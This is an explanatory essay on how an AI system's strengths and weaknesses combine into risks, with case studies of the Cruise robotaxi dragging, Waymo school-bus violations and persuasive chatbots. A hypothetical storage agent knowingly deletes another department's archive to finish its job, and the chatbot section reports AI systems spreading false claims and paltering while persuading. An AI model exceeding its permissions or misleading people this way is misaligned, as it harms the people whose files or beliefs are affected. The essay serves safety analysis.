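# Uneven AI abilities: how a strength in one area and a weakness in another combine into new risks

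## What a critical mismatch is

A *critical mismatch* is a combination of a strength and a weakness in one AI system that causes harm which either alone would cause far less often or not at all. The same system can outperform specialists at one task and fail at another that most adults find easy. Often the failure does little harm, because somebody notices the wrong answer and corrects it. The failure is more serious when using the system's strength safely depends on the task it fails at. For example, a system might be able to make almost any change to a company's computers but be unable to work out reliably which files belong to somebody else.

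Experience with people is a poor guide to AI abilities, because human abilities tend to rise together. Someone who can do university mathematics can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so nobody who has seen the first skill bothers to test the second. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but not in AI systems. The contrast is one of degree. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), points out that no single person is equally good at everything, and that even the average of a large group is higher for some abilities than for others. The paper therefore uses the human pattern as its baseline. A system's *capability profile* is its measured level on each of a set of abilities, with no averaging across them. Its *jaggedness*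 is how far that pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one, so a system that beat people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged.

### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could excel at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic to people. High-level reasoning took much less computation than low-level perception, which became known as Moravec's paradox. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, showed a new version of the paradox. It handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but, according to Morris and colleagues, was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

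The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks in creating and launching a product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of more than 40 percent higher quality than those without it. Other consultants worked on a business case that required checking a spreadsheet against interviews, and they did worse with GPT-4. About 84 percent of those working alone got the case right, against 60 to 70 percent of those who had the model.

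These figures are dated, since the team first posted the study in September 2023 and GPT-4 is far behind current systems. The size of the drop is also partly due to the study's design. In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, co-author Ethan Mollick explains that the team picked the case because GPT-4 would give a wrong but convincing answer to it, and that finding such a case was not easy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common such tasks were, even in 2023. A more durable finding is that how hard a task looked to people did not predict whether GPT-4 could do it.

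In *Jagged Intelligence*, a July 2024 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy extended the idea from tasks at work to the models themselves. He listed failures of leading models that could also solve complex mathematics problems. One misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier". Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlap. According to O'Toole's reconstruction in *Phrase* (2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied to the post within three minutes with a link to the consultants study, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before.

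These particular errors come from 2024 models, and people disagree about whether the pattern will persist in later ones. Karpathy did not think the problem was fundamental and expected better training to fix it, especially training that gives models some sense of what they do and do not know. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, disagrees. The essay in The Yale Review quotes him as saying that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is very fundamental.

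### Why abilities come apart

Part of the explanation is that some abilities are much easier to train than others. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a model gets very good at whatever it can practise, which means it must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions because a computer can check an answer or run the code. Tasks that mix knowledge of the world with context and common sense do not, so developers have to hope that skills learned on other tasks will carry over, and these tasks lag. Morris and colleagues think that training on automatically checkable rewards may increase jaggedness, though they raise this as something for developers to measure.

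Uneven data matter too. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a space of tasks with pockets of high competence and holes of high error that a good average conceals. Shu and Wei's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited budget of adjustments to the model, most of which go to whatever lowers the training error efficiently. Abilities that have little supporting data, or that the training objective barely reflects, get the rest.

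In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained tiny neural networks on a game in which each round has five running totals, but only the first total matters for predicting the next round. A simple classifier reading a network's internal state recovered the first total 97 to 98 percent of the time and the others 5 to 10 percent of the time. The networks had learned the part of the arithmetic that their score depended on and little of the rest. Their average error was tiny, but they still failed on some sequences that Tsiokos built to test them. This is a preprint about toy networks, and he leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

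If this account is roughly right, weaknesses follow a pattern. Many of the abilities that make a strong system safe to use come under *situational judgement*, which means working out what situation one is in, who could be affected and what one has permission to do, and acting on it. This is close to Karpathy's description of what lags. A developer can check automatically whether an agent finished a job, but much less easily whether it should have noticed that the job had become somebody else's business. We would therefore expect the ability to get things done to develop faster than the judgement about whether to do them. This prediction is inferred from an argument about training and needs testing against cases.

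### Two kinds of hazard and their combination

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method of risk analysis from nuclear power and aerospace to AI, and sorts hazards by whether the system succeeds or fails. A *competence-based hazard* is a harm that arises because the system succeeds at something nobody should want done, such as writing an effective fraud script for a criminal. An *incompetence-based hazard* is a harm that arises because the system fails at something it was meant to do, as when a model misreads a dosage.

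Wisakanto and colleagues concede that one could describe every harm as a failure, if only a failure by the designers to specify what they wanted. They still distinguish failure from harmful success because assessors have to look for the two in different ways. Assessors can detect many failures with familiar measures such as accuracy and robustness. Harmful success is harder to find because they have to imagine what a system might do well that nobody thought to forbid. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect harmful success to cause the larger harms.

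Wisakanto and colleagues also claim that an assessor who considers a system's great strengths together with its failings will often find new risk pathways. A *risk pathway* is the chain of steps from a property of a system to a harm in the world. Their example is a system that reasons and plans well but is bad at understanding side effects and following safety guidelines. Such a system can do damage by carrying out an unsafe plan competently. An assessor who tested only its planning or only its grasp of side effects would record a strength or a shortcoming, but would miss the pathway.

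The illustration is plausible, but supporting the word "often" would take a count of real incidents. The general idea that risks combine is less contentious. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", and adds that a shortcoming in a protective measure can itself be a risk source. A critical mismatch is narrower than a combination of risk sources, because one element must be something the system does well and the other something it does badly.

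### The two-way test

In a critical mismatch, a strength enables the system to complete an act or extends the act's effects, while a weakness removes the check that would have stopped it. A harm fits this description if it passes the *two-way test*, which requires that removing the strength alone would have prevented the harm and that repairing the weakness alone would have prevented it too.

The consultants' business case shows how the test works. GPT-4's weakness was that it could not solve the case. If it had been able to, the consultants who relied on it would have received a right answer. Its strength was that it wrote convincingly. If it had written clumsily, the consultants might well have distrusted its wrong answer and worked the case out themselves, as most of the group without AI did. This second half of the test is conjecture, because no group in the experiment received clumsy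 answers from GPT-4.

In the question about strength, removing a strength has to mean lowering it to an ordinary level, such as that of an average employee or an older system that people found useful, and leaving everything else unchanged. If the harm would still have happened at that level, the exceptional ability did not matter. Without this comparison, almost every harm would pass the test, because taking away enough ability will always prevent the accident.

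The question about weakness can also become trivial, because with enough ingenuity one can redescribe any dangerous success as a missing safeguard. For example, one could say that a system wrote a fraud script because it was "weak at refusing". The weakness therefore has to be in an ability that an assessor could test separately from the harm, such as recognising that a request is fraudulent. If the system recognises fraud well but helps anyway, there is no weak ability to repair.

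### Making "neither alone" exact

The two-way test suits a single event, but developers and regulators mostly deal in rates, where applying the phrase "either alone would not cause" takes arithmetic. Epidemiologists have the same problem when two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, seem to do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. One measure they use is the *interaction contrast*, the difference between the two causes' combined effect on risk and the sum of their separate effects.

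Let H stand for how often the harm occurs. The system is either strong or not strong in one ability, and either weak or sound in the ability that acts as a check. That gives four versions of the system and four values of H:

Interaction contrast = H(strong, weak) − H(strong, sound) − H(not strong, weak) + H(not strong, sound)

The contrast is the observed harm, H(strong, weak), minus the harm we would predict if the effects of the strength and the weakness simply added up. The predicted harm is the harm that occurs with neither, H(not strong, sound), plus what the strength adds by itself and what the weakness adds by itself.

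In this example, a company uses an AI agent to free up storage space, and the harm is that a department loses files it needed. The strength is skill at carrying out changes, including getting around locks and error messages. The weakness is poor judgement about whose files are whose. Each cell gives an invented figure for how many jobs in every 1,000 end in a loss.

| Invented figures | Weak judgement | Sound judgement |
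|---|---|---|
| Strong at making changes | 60 | 4 |
| Not strong at making changes | 10 | 2 |

Even a mediocre agent with sound judgement loses something in 2 jobs. Strength alone adds 2 losses, perhaps because a fast agent does more damage when it occasionally slips. Weak judgement alone adds only 8, because the mediocre agent often picks the wrong folder, meets a lock and stops, and an employee sees the error message. If these effects simply added up, a strong agent with weak judgement would cause 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 losses. It causes 60 because it gets past the lock. The contrast, 60 − 4 − 10 + 2 = 48, is the number of losses above that total of 12.

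These rates also give a minimum for how many individual losses pass the two-way test. Suppose the same 1,000 jobs ran under every version. Of the 60 that ended in a loss, at most 4 would still have gone wrong with sound judgement, and at most 10 would still have gone wrong without the strength. Even if those two groups do not overlap, at least 60 − 4 − 10 = 46 losses needed both the strength and the poor judgement, so they pass the test.

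Another invented example has a contrast of zero. An office assistant is very good at producing realistic invoices, which a few dishonest employees exploit, and bad at converting time zones, which makes people miss meetings with clients. The harm is any incident that costs the firm money. With neither trait, there is 1 incident in every 1,000 jobs. The invoice skill alone raises this to 6, the time-zone problem alone raises it to 9, and the two together raise it to 14. The contrast is 14 − 6 − 9 + 1 = 0. The assistant's abilities are very uneven and it has two real problems, but fixing the time-zone problem would not prevent any forged invoices. The assistant has no critical mismatch with respect to this harm.

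In a critical mismatch, both of the "alone" figures are well below the joint figure. A positive contrast does not guarantee this. Suppose that, in the storage example, the strong agent with sound judgement caused 40 losses instead of 4. The contrast would still be positive, at 60 − 40 − 10 + 2 = 12, but repairing the agent's judgement would leave two thirds of the losses in place. That is mainly a dangerous strength which a weakness makes somewhat worse. One workable reading of "far less often" is less than half as often. If both "alone" figures meet that standard, the contrast must be positive, because they add up to less than the joint figure.

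Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether one adds effects or multiplies them. Suppose the rate of harm is 2 with neither the strength nor the weakness, 4 with the strength alone, 10 with the weakness alone and 20 with both. The strength doubles the harm, the weakness multiplies it by five, and both together multiply it by ten, as the separate ratios predict. Someone who works with ratios would therefore report no interaction, but the additive contrast is 20 − 4 − 10 + 2 = 8. The additive answer is usually the useful one for a decision about safety because it counts the extra losses, which here are 8 more departments without their files.

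Filling in all four cells for a real system is hard. A developer can approximate the version without the strength by running an older model or withholding a tool, and can imitate a repair by giving the system the fact it failed to work out. But it is hard to change one ability without affecting others, because abilities share the same internal machinery. In the experiments by Tsiokos, one round of further training on the prediction task made a previously exact calculation inexact. Most claims about mismatches in deployed systems will therefore rest on the two-way test, with one or two cells measured and the rest supported by argument.

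### Plain weaknesses, plain strengths and dispositions

An AI system can cause serious harm without any mismatch, and confusing the cases leads to the wrong remedy.

A plain weakness causes harm without any unusual strength. Suppose the storage agent is cleaning up a folder, misreads a date, and deletes last year's accounts. A far less capable program could have made the same mistake. The remedy is to fix the error, and limiting what the agent can do elsewhere would not help.

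With a plain dangerous strength, the other question fails. If a person with bad intentions asks for working attack software and the system supplies it, better arithmetic or a better sense of whose files are whose would not have helped. Several strengths can also combine. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system, which together allow sophisticated attack planning that no subset of them would. Such a combination can have a large interaction contrast, but it is not a critical mismatch because it includes no weakness. Improving the system's other abilities would not reduce the danger and might increase it.

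The hardest case to separate is a *disposition*, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Suppose the storage agent correctly writes in its working notes that an archive belongs to another department and that it has no permission to touch it, then deletes the archive because that is the quickest way to finish. The result is still 60 losses in 1,000 jobs, but the agent understood the situation, so teaching it more about who owns what would not help. The developer would have to change what the system does with its knowledge, or block the action. This problem is hard to spot with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, which Wisakanto and colleagues observe typically struggle to measure a system's propensity to use its capabilities towards particular ends.

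One way to tell a weakness from a disposition is to ask the system separately whose archive it is and whether the system may delete it. A wrong answer points to a weakness. A right answer is harder to interpret, because a system may answer correctly when asked and still fail to use the fact in the middle of a long job. Similarly, a network in Tsiokos's toy experiments could hold a quantity in readable form without using it in the prediction that needed it. Failing to use a known fact in a decision counts as weak situational judgement, because that ability includes acting on what one has worked out. Evidence of a disposition has to come from the job itself, in signs that the system was taking the relevant fact into account when it acted and went ahead regardless.

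## A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that no longer runs robotaxis, so its software is a poor guide to what today's cars can do. The case is still useful because the records are detailed enough to apply the two-way test to each stage of the accident.

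Most of those records come from Cruise. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The company also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator, with a redacted version of Exponent's analysis as its appendix. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two into a single timeline. He advises readers to assume that both put Cruise in the best possible light, so the findings that count against the company are more credible.

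### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi, which had no passengers or safety driver, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light changed, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The software predicted she would be out of the way in time, so the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in front of the Nissan.

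The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software had been tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, and afterwards it detected her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, about 21.5 feet ahead of the car. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The brake command came half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise's public summary of the findings described the impact as unavoidable. That may be true for a human driver, but by Exponent's figures a computer could have avoided it.

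The front left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was already under way. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body was making a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her, and the software had never identified that a person was under the car.

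After a collision, Cruise's cars could either pull over out of traffic or stay where they were. A collision detection subsystem chose between the two using features such as where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. In this case it classified a frontal collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over. The car's own body had partly hidden the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A mapping error also contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

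### Applying the two-way test

The woman was first hit by the robotaxi and then dragged, and only the dragging could be the result of a critical mismatch. The first impact was mostly due to a plain weakness, since the software failed to anticipate the danger and braked late. The pull-over manoeuvre played no part in that impact.

If the collision detection had worked properly, the car would probably not have dragged the pedestrian. Cruise told NHTSA that a car with its corrected software would have remained stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, repeats this only as a statement by Cruise. The claim is plausible, though, because staying stationary was already an option and the subsystem only had to select it.

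A car that could not pull over by itself would have stopped on top of her and waited for help. She would still have had whatever injuries the impact caused, but the car would not have dragged her.

If "ordinary" means the level of an average driver, a robotaxi with ordinary ability could still have pulled over, since every licensed driver can. But this robotaxi began to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping, with nobody's approval, which an average driver does not do. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known that there had been some sort of impact and would have investigated before driving on. Even a few seconds' pause would have given the remote assistants time to connect. They saw on slightly delayed video that the pedestrian had been on the hood, and they could hear the bumps. The dragging therefore passes the test, but the strength involved is only an everyday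 driving skill, carried out faster and more independently than a person would.

Cruise had built the manoeuvre as a safety feature. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, and Cruise had already been heavily criticised for robotaxis that stalled and blocked streets. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged designs that moved the car quickly. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but the standard defines this only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

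### Why separate tests could miss the danger

Suppose a tester tells the car to pull over after a collision and measures whether it gets clear of traffic without hitting anything. A good score shows that the car can carry out the manoeuvre, but the tester has assumed that pulling over is the right response.

A test of collision detection alone might count how many collisions the software detects and how many it labels correctly. The robotaxi detected this collision but mislabelled it, in circumstances so unusual that such errors would barely affect an average. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test that ends at labelling would also leave out the harm, which comes from what the car does next.

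Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to what engineers call functional insufficiencies, cases where a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

A joint test would follow the whole sequence from impact to rest. Testers would put a dummy low in the car's path, vary the point of impact, hide the dummy from the lidar, and count any later movement by the car as a failure. They could also give the pull-over software a false "side impact" label while a dummy lay under the car, to see whether any other signal would keep the car still. In the real crash, neither the camera view of the pedestrian's legs nor the bumps kept it still.

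Such a test doesn't require anyone to foresee the Nissan. This matters because Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through an impact like this one, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". A tester who starts from the pair of abilities only has to ask what the car would do if it were wrong about where a person was. After the crash, Cruise did spend about three weeks searching for comparable circumstances, using historical driving data and extensive simulations.

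### The remedy and the end of Cruise

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software in their collision detection subsystem. The update thus repaired the weakness and left the cars' ability to pull over in place.

Koopman recommends limiting the strength as well. After a collision, the car should wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting also protects against misreadings that nobody has discovered yet, whereas better detection covers only the kinds of collision that engineers thought to include. However, it leaves more cars stationary in traffic lanes, and the protection depends on the remote assistant's judgement.

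California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work (GM, 2024). By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and no vehicles on public roads were using its software.

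### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had a similar problem, though with less serious results so far. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

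The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It had not caused the behaviour until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. A car waiting for a bus could then wrongly infer that it was blocking the bus and move to make way. It would have stayed put if it had lacked the feature or predicted correctly. As in the Cruise case, the error came from a strength combined with a weakness, although making way for a bus is again a modest strength.

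Waymo's remedy instead restricted when the helpful manoeuvre could happen. The update stopped the software from prioritising not blocking the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. It also made other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

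The violations continued. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 so far that school year, including five after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five alone don't prove that the remedy failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026.

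At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Koopman had recommended much the same step, pausing to consult a person, for Cruise's cars in a different situation.

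It is still unclear whether the remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November 2026 that NHTSA had opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier fix was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the date Waymo reported completing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which may or may not include the original fault.

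### How a good record multiplies a rare weakness

The school-bus incidents illustrate a second way a strength can add to a harm. Waymo's safety record supports the case for putting more of its cars on the road, where they will encounter more of the situations they handle badly.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, by Waymo's own comparisons, its cars have 80 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 percent fewer accidents involving pedestrians. These figures average over all kinds of driving and count only crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted, so the figures could remain excellent while violations accumulated.

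At a constant failure rate, a fleet commits more violations as its encounters increase. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet fails at one in every 2,000 encounters with a stopped bus. At 100 encounters a week, it commits a violation about once every 20 weeks, which people might dismiss as a fluke. At 3,000 encounters a week, it commits three every two weeks, although no individual car has become worse. The actual rate is unknown. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters weekly across the country. The Austin district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week, but that figure covers one city, so dividing it by the national number of encounters would be misleading.

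Even a very rare fault is likely to appear once a fleet has driven enough miles. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Government Technology. Over that distance, a fault as rare as Cruise's, by Cruise's own estimate, would cause one to ten dangerous collisions. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars share Cruise's fault, but a few million miles of road tests would probably miss a fault that rare.

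Robotaxis replace human drivers who also pass school buses, so a larger fleet raises the total number of violations only if the robotaxis do this more often than the drivers they replace. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figures for them. Unlike human drivers, thousands of robotaxis can get the same fault within weeks from one software release, though a release also allowed Waymo to update every affected car in 12 days.

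In this second route, the strength contributes to the risk by influencing people's decisions about where and when the cars may drive. Limiting where and when they drive is therefore a remedy that requires no change to the software. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons when students were using the buses. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It has accepted limits of this kind elsewhere. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, on freeway construction zones, records that the company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026, with software that recognises those zones better and slows down when the car may be in one.

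## Chatbots that persuade better than they inform

AI systems now change people's minds more effectively than trained human persuaders do, at least in text conversations. The same systems sometimes get their facts wrong, and people who can't tell which claims are false may end up believing them. Morris and colleagues briefly mention this combination as a risk, and experiments with tens of thousands of people now make it possible to test whether it occurs.

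Unusually, several methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so developers may create the mismatch while trying to improve the system. Improving a car's ability to pull over, by contrast, doesn't make its collision detection worse.

### How persuasive the systems are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI systems with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The team, led from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The researchers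 measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI systems did. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, 8.2 fewer than the AI systems. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 5.9 points fewer than the AI systems.

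The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real, but deciding what to do with a pound is very different from deciding how to vote.

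Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' pace and message length, the two sides were equally persuasive, though by then the debaters had also had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The limits on pace and length cut the number of checkable claims in an AI system's side of the conversation from about 37 to about 12.

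### More claims, fewer of them accurate

If chatbots persuade through the volume of what they say, it matters how much of it is true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already examined this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger study later published in *Science*. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and measured persuasion in much the same way.

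To measure accuracy, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as accurate. Because a model may be unreliable at grading models, two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages. Their ratings agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.84), but the whole sample came from one version of GPT-4o.

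Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. But accuracy fell under several of the methods that made models more persuasive:

| What changed | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to persuade with facts and evidence | 10.6 points, against 8.3 under a basic instruction | GPT-4o: 62%, against 78% under other instructions |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (Llama models) | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 points |
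| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025, against August 2024) | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 points |

Instructing the chatbot to use facts worked better than storytelling, moral appeals and every other strategy the team tried. In the second method, the researchers trained a *reward model* on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one to send. The third comparison is between two versions of the same product that OpenAI trained differently after the initial training on text.

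Greater persuasiveness does not always come with lower accuracy. When the team gave open models of different sizes the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness almost unchanged. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI persuasion, increased persuasiveness by less than one point, a smaller effect than that of the instruction to use facts.

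### Does the harm need both?

An inaccurate chatbot that nobody believes does little damage, and a persuasive chatbot that tells the truth may do some good. With the 2025 figures, we can roughly estimate how much the two properties add to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims, with 16.0 percent inaccurate. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that was inaccurate gives the false claims a listener heard:

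| False claims per conversation | 29.7% inaccurate | 16.0% inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 claims | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 5.6 claims | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The 6.6 and the 0.9 describe conversations that took place, while the other two cells are calculations of what would happen if only one property changed. The interaction contrast is 6.6 − 3.5 − 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.3, so more than a third of the false claims in the most persuasive conversations come from the two properties working together. Restoring accuracy to the study's average would still leave 3.5 false claims, slightly more than half, so the case narrowly misses the "less than half" standard for a critical mismatch unless accuracy is raised above that average.

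The political experiments measured opinions about policy, not whether people believed the false claims they heard. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured false belief more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version; in both, the instructions allowed it to lie. The third used the standard version but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

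| GPT-4o | Argued | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Share of claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | for | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Safeguards removed | against | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | for | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard | against | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | for | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Told to be accurate | against | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o argued against the theories, it was persuasive and mostly accurate, and people's beliefs improved. When it argued for them with permission to lie, the harm was about as large as the benefit had been. Instructing it to be accurate cut the harm by more than 60 percent while preserving most of the benefit, which suggests that the harm depended on the inaccuracy.

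Part of this drop, though, came from conversations in which GPT-4o never made the case for the theory. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Belief among these participants fell by 14.4 points. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its usual effect. The reduction in harm therefore meets the "less than half" standard only if the failures to argue count as part of the repair. It seems reasonable to count them, since the demand for accuracy is what made the false case hard to argue.

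True statements can also mislead. Even in the standard experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. A fact-checker who examines claims one at a time would catch invented evidence but miss paltering. A full repair would therefore require getting individual facts right and also noticing when a set of true statements supports a false conclusion.

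There is less evidence about poor persuaders. In the 2025 study, a small Llama model made inaccurate claims about as often as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5, more than 30 percent of the time. The Llama model moved opinions by about 6 points, and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 in a later round. Ordinary people in the 2026 experiments had about a third of the AI systems' effect. Making a chatbot less persuasive would thus reduce the harm substantially, but whether by more than half depends on whether the small Llama model or an ordinary person is the standard for comparison. A persuader that is both weak and accurate should be the least harmful of the four combinations, but none of these experiments measured false beliefs after a conversation with one.

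### Did training produce the weakness?

Making a model more persuasive may damage its ability to be accurate, which would explain the trade-off. Alternatively, the model may still be able to be accurate but make more avoidable errors when it has to produce many claims. A better instruction might fix the second problem, but the first would require retraining.

Two of the three methods in the 2025 study can't have damaged the model, since neither changed it. An instruction only affects what a model does in that conversation, and the reward model chose among replies the chatbot had already drafted. Only OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o involved further training. That training was not public and could have changed many things at once, so the drop in accuracy may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

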